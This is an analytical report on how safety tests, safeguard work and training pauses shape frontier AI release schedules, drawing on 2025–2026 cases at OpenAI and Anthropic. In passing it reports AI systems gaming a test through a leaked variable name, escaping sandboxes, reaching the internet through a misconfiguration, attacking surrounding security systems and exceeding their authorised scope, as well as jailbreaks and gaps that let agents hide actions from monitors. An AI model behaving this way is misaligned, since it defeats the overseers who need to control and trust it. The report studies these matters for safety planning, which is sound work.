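Early runs also expose faults in the tests themselves. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints inferred that only one would from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI lists this among the reasons for retiring the test. A fault like that is much easier to deal with before the final tests begin.

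A developer can also postpone a test until after release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best-performing models refuse more than 90%. The test therefore could not delay the limited release, but those organisations already had the model when the result arrived.

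#### Automated suites

Automated tests save time because a developer can prepare them once and run them on every new checkpoint. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used stored prompts from earlier red-teaming instead of having people attack the new model directly. It argued that these prompts were still difficult enough to be informative.

Reusing old attacks shows whether a new model resists them, but it can't reveal an attack that works only on the new model. OpenAI built one test set from attacks on o3-mini, so that model's low score was to be expected. It avoided unsafe answers only 26% of the time, compared with 51% for the newer GPT-4.5. Human red-teamers might find attacks that work only on the new model, but they need time with a late version of it.

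Automated tests also go out of date. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests before Astra's release because models were scoring too highly for the results to be informative. Astra then scored 100% on a newer public test, ExploitBench, possibly because it had seen some of the software flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra came out on 3 September, so OpenAI could not have finished that test much earlier. A planner can prepare the software that runs such a test months ahead, but has to leave time shortly before the release to add newly disclosed flaws.

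#### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in a company for months can learn its systems and develop experiments before the final checkpoint exists. Apollo had a four-month placement of this kind at OpenAI. A similar placement at Anthropic might have helped with Opus 4.6, when Apollo lacked the time to develop its experiments. Embedded evaluators still have to repeat some tests on the final model, but they can start with tools that already work. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outside testing during training for a different reason: a misaligned model could do harm before its release.

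Embedding may make assessors somewhat less independent. Chan's point about staying on good terms with developers applies more strongly to a team that relies on one company for months of access. OpenAI's usual terms for outside assessors already include non-disclosure agreements and company approval before publication. OpenAI reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and does not tie payment to the results. These terms allow critical findings, but OpenAI still decides what assessors can publish.

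Outside experts can instead review the developer's methods. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to estimate how dangerous others could make it. It then had outside assessors examine its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the final procedure based on their recommendations. Much of this kind of review can happen before the last checkpoint is ready, and the assessors don't need as much computing power as the developer, but they don't measure the model independently.

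### What outside requirements may add

A law could lengthen a testing window or make an optional test a condition of release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers some evidence of how regulation affects release dates. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

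GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases it found. Data protection law appears to have been the biggest obstacle, especially where companies trained models on personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Safety testing rules rarely appear in this record. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. However, the Act's provisions for general-purpose models had been in force for only ten months when the data ended, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Delays became less common over time. The companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, although they limited some other models to selected organisations.

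The figures compare regions, which limits their use for planning. A mandatory test that delayed a model everywhere would not appear in the data, because it would leave no gap between the United States and Europe. A later European launch doesn't change the date of the first release. The percentages also combine late releases with models that never arrived, so they can't be converted into an average number of weeks. GovAI does give the length of one notable delay, the EU's 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model. European developers could still build on the model as soon as American ones could.

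GovAI's report has not had formal peer review, and its explanations of why companies acted as they did are based on public sources. Someone planning for a future testing rule would do better to add the required window to the schedule and recalculate the critical path.

### How long sign-off takes

Developers often describe who approves a release but rarely publish how long approval takes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" but does not give its length. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team at Anthropic tests the model, a second team criticises the findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer receives the results before Amodei decides. Each of these steps needs the output of the one before, so a slow review at any point could delay the release.

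Anthropic set aside 24 hours for its review of Mythos Preview, a rare published figure, but that review came before internal use. For releases, dates sometimes put an upper limit on how long sign-off took. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024 and OpenAI released the model on 12 September, so sign-off took at most three days if leaders waited for METR's complete results. Otherwise, sign-off did not depend on METR finishing its tests. The same reasoning gives at most six days for GPT-5, counting from METR's preliminary results.

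Neither limit shows how long leaders spent on the decision, because they could have reviewed most of the evidence while the tests were still running. A developer that blames sign-off for a delay could support the claim by giving the date the reviewers received the last report they needed and the date they decided.

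## Timing the safeguards that must be ready before a release

Safeguard work ends only when the safeguard is good enough, whereas a testing window can end on a fixed date whatever the results. Nobody knows beforehand how many repairs a safeguard will need. A developer trains a misuse classifier, has people and automated systems attack it, repairs the weaknesses they find, and tests it again. The repeat test has to include the old attacks, because a repair can reopen a gap that an earlier repair closed.

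How early this work can start depends on the kind of safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates training that changes a model's behaviour, such as with examples of refusals, from systems that detect and block misuse. Refusal training is part of post-training, so it has to wait for the pretrained model. A classifier that reads only the text going into and out of a model may still work when reused from an earlier product. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, needs fitting to each new model.

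### Why the end date moves

In the invented 23-week schedule, safeguard building takes 8 weeks and has 2 weeks of float. Suppose those 8 weeks consist of 5 weeks to build a first version, a week of attacks, a week of repairs, and a second week of attacks that finds nothing serious. Each further repair adds two weeks, one for the repair and one for the new attacks.

| Repairs needed | Length of safeguard work (weeks) | Release (week) |
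|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 | 23 |
| 1 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 |
| 4 | 14 | 27 |

If each round of attacks has a chance p of finding a serious weakness, the average length in weeks is

5 + (1 + p) / (1 − p)

and the chance of a late release is p³, the chance that the first three rounds all find something. With p at one half, the work takes 8 weeks on average. A planner who used only that average would expect no delay, yet there is a one in eight chance of one. With p at three quarters, the average rises to 12 weeks and the chance of a delay to 42%. The formula assumes that p stays the same from round to round. In practice it may fall as engineers fix the obvious weaknesses, or rise as the attackers get better.

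A developer can fix the date by limiting the number of rounds. It then has to release with any weaknesses the last round found, and either accept them or repair them afterward. In this schedule, the limit saves time only if the work would otherwise have needed a third repair.

### The delays of 2026

Four releases or groups of releases waited for safeguards or better model behaviour in 2026. To measure a delay, we need to know when the model would otherwise have come out. That date was reported for only one of the four, and only to the month.

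| Case | Known dates | Earlier planned date | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, general release | Internal use 24 February; partners 7 April; general release of a Mythos-class model 9 June | None public | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Warning 7 August; rollout 3 September | None public | 27 days from the warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Rollout halted 28 September | October, no day given | Open-ended |
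| Anthropic's new frontier models | Hold announced 30 November | None public | Open-ended |

#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access in April through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, a date given in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

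In October, Amodei wrote on X, in reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). By his account, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. In his November essay, he again wrote that he and his company have at times given up revenue or commercial lead, but he did not say how much.

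Counting from February to June overstates the delay, because the model employees started using on 24 February was an early version and Anthropic had published no date for a general release. If Anthropic could have released the final model to everyone on 7 April, when the partners got it, the delay was nine weeks.

Even nine weeks may overstate how long the safeguards delayed the release, because a public launch also needs servers. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that scarce computing power probably influenced the decision too. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from running Claude through certain outside agent tools, and its website had been available only 98.73% of the time over 90 days. If Anthropic would not have had enough capacity until the middle of May, the safeguards delayed the general release by less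 than four weeks. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that Amodei's reason was false, but his claim about the lost lead depends on a launch date he hasn't given.

The safeguards were challenged again soon after the June release, when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, told the US government that it had found a jailbreak (a way around the protections) in Mythos and Fable. The warning triggered export controls, and on 12 June the commerce secretary told Amodei to resolve the problem quickly. Cybersecurity experts later wrote that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Planners should therefore keep some engineers free after launch to fix weaknesses that outsiders find.

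#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August and then increased its testing of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that on 1 September the company still declined to give a time frame for the release. The rollout began on 3 September.

Astra had not come out by 7 August, so the extra work that followed the warning could have delayed it by at most 27 days. The figure is probably lower, since OpenAI was still evaluating the model and presumably had other launch work left. OpenAI writes that it delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release over several weeks, which doesn't necessarily mean the model came out several weeks late. An earlier pause in training, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test, may have caused further delay.

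Less than four weeks is short for this much work, and OpenAI managed it partly because it already had most of the safeguards. It had strengthened them with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. For Astra, it focused on training the model to refuse and on detecting misuse spread over several conversations. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

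Some red-teaming and repair continued up to the release and after it. Two days before the rollout, OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming and retesting every jailbreak it had found before. It planned to handle later discoveries through a response team on call around the clock. OpenAI evidently did not require a round of attacks that found nothing before release.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version on 28 September, this time over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the public release was planned for October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

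A model that exceeds its authority can take longer to fix than a weak classifier. Engineers can retrain a classifier without changing the model, but fixing the model may require more post-training and then a new set of final tests. If the final tests in the invented schedule found such a fault when they ended at week 21, two more weeks of post-training and three weeks of repeat tests would end at week 26, and release would move from week 23 to week 27.

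Good results for one version may not carry over to the next. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs. Less than four weeks after calling Astra its most aligned model, OpenAI stopped Astra's successor for unauthorised behaviour.

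Reports differ on whether OpenAI postponed the release or abandoned it. Reuters' headline uses "shelves", while the Otago Daily Times' headline is *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI abandoned the model, there is no delay in weeks to measure, and the time lost depends on when a replacement arrives.

#### Anthropic's November hold

Amodei's essay of 30 November covers several delays that are easy to confuse. A summary of Johnson's (2026) article, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay applies to a release, but it applies to the start of pretraining. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new frontier models.

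The press reports don't name the models whose release was paused, and they describe the pause's scope differently. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause for new advanced models in general. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers only "some" frontier models and lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Products already on sale stayed available. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, although only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2.

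The safest reading is that the hold covers at least one unreleased frontier model and none of the products then on general sale. Mythos 5.2 might also be waiting for a wider release, but the reports don't connect it with the hold.

Amodei calls the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly" but does not publish the original dates. Tech Trenches, a sceptical commentary site, objects that outsiders never saw the planned date for the postponed pretraining and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is ready. The same objection applies to the release hold. A developer could answer it by giving an outside evaluator, before a hold begins, the planned release date and the standard the classifiers must meet.

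### Safeguards prepared in advance

If a policy halts deployment until safeguards are ready, the length of the delay depends on how far the safeguards lag behind the model. A developer can avoid this delay by starting work on the safeguards before any model needs them.

Two launches in 2025 followed this approach. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with ASL-3 protections already in place. ASL-3 was the third AI safety level in Anthropic's policy at the time, and it included classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic had published research on such classifiers earlier that year. It applied the protections as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them.

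In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, with the biology safeguards for a High model.

Neither company announced a delay for safeguards at these launches, and both products went to ordinary customers. We'd expect this if the safeguard work had enough float, but it doesn't prove that early preparation avoided a delay. Neither company had published an earlier date, so either launch could have slipped without outsiders noticing. The month between OpenAI's description and its release doesn't measure how long the safeguard work took, because that work had begun before the description.

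Another weakness of the comparison with Mythos is that the 2025 safeguards were mainly for biology, while the 2026 delays were mainly about cybersecurity. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that refusals can reduce biological risk without hurting defenders much, while cyber defenders often need the same abilities as attackers. A cyber classifier has to distinguish attackers from defenders even though they ask similar questions, and that may take more rounds of repair however early the work starts.

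Starting earlier would still make a delay less likely. If safeguard building in the invented schedule began at week 8, four weeks before pretraining ends, its float would grow from 2 weeks to 6, and the work could then need four repairs without delaying the release. With an even chance of a serious weakness in each round, the risk of a delay would fall from one in eight to one in 32. Only safeguards that don't depend on the new model can start that early, so the gain would be smaller for refusal training and probes.

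A developer that prepares early may also build protections that the next model turns out not to need, and strict protections can drive customers away. Amodei wrote in October that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this to win business. He also reported that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

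### Staged access

A developer that isn't ready for a general release can begin with staged access, which means offering a model first to vetted users, or without its riskiest functions, while safeguard work continues. OpenAI used an early form in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in increasing sizes. The forum post *Staged release* recounts that the version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came out in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview by user, and OpenAI limited Astra by both user and function.

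Staged access divides one release gate into two. In the variation of the invented schedule where safeguards take 14 weeks, vetted users can have the model at week 23 if their access requires only the final tests, launch engineering and a sign-off. The general public gets it at week 27, after a second sign-off. A developer could then truthfully report that the model came out on time, even though general release was four weeks late.

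The four weeks are most valuable when the first users can do something useful with them. Glasswing's partners could look for flaws in widely used software before everyone else had a Mythos-class model. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, describes the plan as letting defenders patch important software first and deciding on wider access based on how that went. The advantage is temporary. By October, about six months after the partners got access, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

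The limits can also fail during the first stage. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Removing risky functions from a general version relies partly on the model's refusals, and Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. OpenAI has classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse that gets past the refusals, but an attacker who gets past all of these can use the risky functions without being a vetted user.

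Vetting users also does little to stop a model from acting without authorization. The model can cause damage even when a trustworthy partner gives it an ordinary task, so monitoring has to be ready for the first stage. For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user may have to review a flagged action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged action stops the task.

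Tighter limits affect legitimate users too. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some defensive security work and even some long tasks unrelated to security. Defenders outside the first group must use the restricted version, although they may face the same attackers as those in it. Big Technology asks who benefits when the most capable models go to a handful of companies that already dominate the industry.

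A long first stage can also add risk. AI Futures Notes suggests that keeping public models well behind internal ones might give defenders the greatest advantage against catastrophic misuse, but at a high economic cost and only if the developer is disciplined enough to maintain the gap. If the public later gets a much more capable model in one jump, the earlier delays could make matters worse. A developer planning a second stage therefore needs to allow time for people outside the vetted group to prepare, as well as for its own engineers to finish the classifiers.

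## Timing the conditions on starting or resuming a training run

A release gate can't prevent harm during training or the developer's own use of the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post, describes three such harms. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers, and this could begin during training. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn raises the same concern in calling for outside testing during training.

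The model responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had begun training in May or June. OpenAI never intended to release it, so even the strictest release gate would not have applied to it.

Tests before internal use can miss problems too. In the same month, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks. After a few employees began using it, the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused their access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring that follows a whole task.

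The deadline for each safety measure depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Security against theft has to be ready earliest. METR points out that training is much less reversible than release or internal use. A company can withdraw a model from its users, but thieves can still steal the weights of a model that nobody is running. Monitoring has to be ready before a model in training can run code or use other tools. Controls on staff can wait until staff have access. Requiring all of this before pretraining would delay the run for some work that could safely finish later.

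A gate before training also has to rely on forecasts, because there is no model to test. METR recommends that developers predict what a planned model will be able to do and avoid training one that their protections can't handle. Overestimating the model's abilities makes the developer wait for protections it doesn't need, while underestimating them lets the run start without enough protection. METR still considers tests before release necessary to address misuse by outside users.

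### The pauses of 2026

Before 2026, developers had rarely publicly stopped work on a model. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. The table lists five holds from that summer and autumn.

| Hold | Dates | What stopped | What continued |
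|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause | Two weeks, probably starting by 30 July | RL training of the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Other research and product work |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Until 28 August; start of the hold not given | A run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Astra work at OpenAI | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Work that did not meet the new security requirements | Work that did |
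| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | From November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research projects |

OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September say that the summer RL pause lasted two weeks but don't give its dates. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by 30 July, Altman had said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. If he meant the two-week pause, it had begun by then and ended by 13 August. He may instead have meant an earlier, broader stop immediately after the incident, when OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a restricted way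 to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

The hold on the largest RL run lasted longer. If the hold began with the two-week pause, and that pause had begun by 30 July, the run was on hold for at least 29 days. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it isn't clear whether the run had begun before the hold. If the run wasn't due to start until mid-August, the hold delayed it by only about two weeks.

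The two holds would also have affected different releases. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training, so it could have delayed Astra by up to two weeks. The largest run was for later versions, so holding it could delay only those. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. OpenAI writes that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not say how many weeks any project lost.

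#### Dating the September pause

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

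NDTV's syndicated text probably dropped the last digit of "20", since both dates could be right only if OpenAI kept training its most capable models for 18 days after the incident. The date matters to anyone using the case as a benchmark, because a pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

OpenAI used the 11 days to attack its own research systems. Teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. The agents used these to escape their sandboxes (isolated test environments), move between systems and reach the internet. They did not find an easy route to the internet that also evaded OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut frontier training off from the internet, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed.

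Some repairs depend on people outside the company. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An AI company that finds such a flaw during a pause may have to write its own patch or stop using the tool until an official update arrives.

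The next pause could also be shorter or longer than eleven days. OpenAI can reuse the offline training environment it has built, which should save time. But more capable agents may find more flaws, and each would need a fix and a new test.

Outsiders know when OpenAI resumed but have less evidence about whether its defences were ready. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

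The September pause doesn't explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a week later. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI says the model was not one of those paused. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs. If it succeeds, it will have lost an RL stage and the tests that followed, but it won't need another pretraining run.

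### The dispute over Anthropic's six weeks

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's hold was not a response to a safety or security incident, according to Amodei. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he calls the extra time "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay is nearly half the gap.

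#### Whether outsiders can check it

Tech Trenches fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, but the published months allow a rough check. A delay from November to January can be exactly six weeks only if the original date was between 20 and 30 November and the new one is between 1 and 11 January. An earlier original date or a later new one would mean a longer delay, up to 13 weeks if pretraining moved from 1 November to 31 January. "At least six weeks" is consistent with all of these delays.

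Amodei published his essay on 30 November, by which time any November start date had arrived. From the published dates alone, an outsider can't rule out that the run was already late for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of chips, and that Anthropic then used the time for safety work. No evidence suggests this happened. Anthropic could settle the matter without publishing its plans by letting embedded evaluators read the schedule as it stood in October and report whether the delay is real. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants such evaluators to have access like an employee's.

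They could also report on the standard for ending the delay. Anthropic plans to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so a planner should treat six weeks as a minimum.

#### Whether it costs six weeks

When pretraining starts six weeks late, safety work may account for only part of the delay. If new chips or data would not have been ready until mid-December, the run could not have started in November anyway, and the safety work caused only the delay after mid-December.

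Research during the wait can also recover some time. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Small experiments can show how to train a model more efficiently, and the delayed run can use those findings. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of waiting reduces the computing power needed for the same result by 2%. After six weeks, the 12 weeks of pretraining in the invented schedule would shrink to 12 × 0.98⁶, or about 10.6 weeks, and the run would finish about 4.6 weeks late instead of 6. At 5% a week, it would finish about 2.8 weeks late.

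Anthropic may recover less than this, because some of the staff it has moved to safety work came from the pretraining and RL teams. The company might also use the gains to train a more capable model over the full 12 weeks. The release would then be six weeks late, but customers would get a better model than originally planned.

#### Which work has to come first

The delay would also be shorter if some of the safety work could overlap with the run. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data to make its models better aligned. The data has to be improved before the run uses it. Anthropic is also assessing the safety of new algorithms, including how easily it could monitor a model built with them, before adopting them in training. An algorithm that shapes the whole run has to pass this assessment before the run starts.

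Work on protecting the weights may be able to overlap more with training. A model in its first week of pretraining can do very little, so its weights are hardly worth stealing. If a developer required full security only from the seventh week, six weeks of security work could run alongside the first six weeks of pretraining without delaying the run. But the developer might have to move a large run from one computing cluster to another, or stop it partway through if the security work overran. Thieves could also steal the training methods as early as the first day.

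Anthropic wants to protect those methods too, and it has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the time Amodei announced the delay. How much longer the work will take is hard to estimate from that number, since it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. If the restricted clusters are ready before the run starts, the case for waiting depends mainly on the data, the algorithms and whatever security work can't be done during the run.

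#### Whether it is long enough

Amodei judges six weeks by how much it hurts a company in a close race. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a more demanding idea of slowing down. Its August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or internationally.

By this definition, the effect of Anthropic's delay depends on its rivals. If Anthropic would have been the first to reach a given level and its closest rival is four weeks behind and doesn't wait, a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones the first such model by four weeks. The delay doesn't postpone that model at all if Anthropic would have been second. The rival's arrival date limits the postponement in the same way that the next-longest path limits the time saved by cutting a task from a schedule.

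Anthropic's delay can still make its own model safer, which was the stated purpose. Amodei doesn't present the delay as enough for the industry. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants governments and companies to control its pace together. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a more ambitious international effort to control the pace of frontier development and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. On both views, a six-week delay at one company does little to slow the field unless others also wait.

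### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances its capabilities and using that model to help develop a more powerful one. Sambad English reports that the wait is meant to give researchers time to examine the model. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. His outline for legislation includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build ever more capable successors.

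A 14-day wait doesn't cost 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work r times as fast as it is with the old one. In a wait of w days, they do w days' worth of work at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken w/r days. The time lost is therefore

w − w/r = w(1 − 1/r)

The table gives the loss in days for several assumed values of r.

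| Assumed r | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.05 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 45 |

The value of r is easy to overestimate. It compares the new model with the one researchers already have, so it excludes any speed-up they already get from AI. It also covers all the work on the critical path, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. If a new model does coding ten times as fast but coding is only a fifth of that work, r is 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.2, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before.

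The loss is probably smaller than the formula gives, because people need time to learn what a model is good at. The formula assumes that every researcher would switch to the new model on the first day and use it equally well at once. The loss would recur with each generation that has to wait.

As long as the rule covers only work on successors, it doesn't delay the release of the model subject to the wait, because final tests and launch engineering can continue. Mythos Preview, for example, reached outside partners six weeks after its internal use began on 24 February. A 14-day wait from that date would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before this limited release. A 60-day wait would have ended on 25 April and a 90-day wait on 25 May. Under either, partners would have had the model for weeks before Anthropic's own researchers could use it to build a successor.

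How much a waiting period slows research also depends on when it starts. If researchers may use early checkpoints until training ends, they can have weeks of help from nearly the same model before the wait begins, and the rule does little. If the rule also bars those checkpoints, the formula underestimates the slowdown, because researchers lose use of the model before the end of training as well as during the 14 days. A developer that adopts a waiting period should therefore state which versions it covers and what event starts it.

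Fourteen days is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic set aside to review Mythos Preview before internal use. But both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's model for long tasks showed problems in use that earlier checks had missed. Standard tests alone could miss the same kind of problem, however long the examination lasts. The wait will be more useful if Anthropic spends it giving the model long, realistic tasks under close monitoring.

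### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, OpenAI published guidelines for safer RL training and described safety cases as the goal it was working towards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to a model still in training.

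The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training. A developer can test containment before a run begins. OpenAI recommends having checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes and every service a model could reach during training, after analyzing whether this is safe. Monitoring can also be in place from the start, with an alert that contacts staff and automatically pauses the affected run. Records of the agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter, so investigators can rely on them.

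Much of the evidence on alignment arrives only during the run. The developer can clean the training data beforehand and adjust the automated graders to penalise cheating, but it can't know until later whether this worked. OpenAI therefore recommends tracking whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and setting thresholds that block further progress. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, which would make its good results less reassuring. OpenAI also recommends keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from graders, because training against that reasoning could teach a model to hide what it is doing from the monitors.

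A safety case written before the run can thus go out of date during training. Keeping it current requires reviews, and how much these delay release depends on whether training stops for them. Suppose the six weeks of post-training in the invented schedule include two reviews of three days each. If training stops for both, release comes six days later. If training continues while reviewers examine a saved checkpoint, a good result causes no delay, but after a bad one the developer returns to the checkpoint and discards three days of training. With an assumed one-in-ten chance of a bad result at each review, the two reviews together delay release by an average of 0.6 days, not counting repairs, which either method would need.

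The weakness of the faster method is that, for up to three days, the developer keeps training a model that the review may find unsafe. That may be acceptable for a model that only answers questions in a closed environment. It is much harder to defend for one that can run code, since the Hugging Face break-in began during such work.

When OpenAI published the guidelines, it called complete safety cases "an aspirational north star" and did not claim to have them. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. According to The Tribune, OpenAI resumed training after security tests, repairs, and improvements to monitoring and shutdown. These steps correspond to the containment and monitoring parts of a safety case.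 The Tribune mentions no alignment result that the models had to achieve first. thezvi doubts that even the full set of measures would be enough but thinks it would be a great improvement on current practice.

By the end of November, OpenAI wanted a similar condition for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind, and it cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause.

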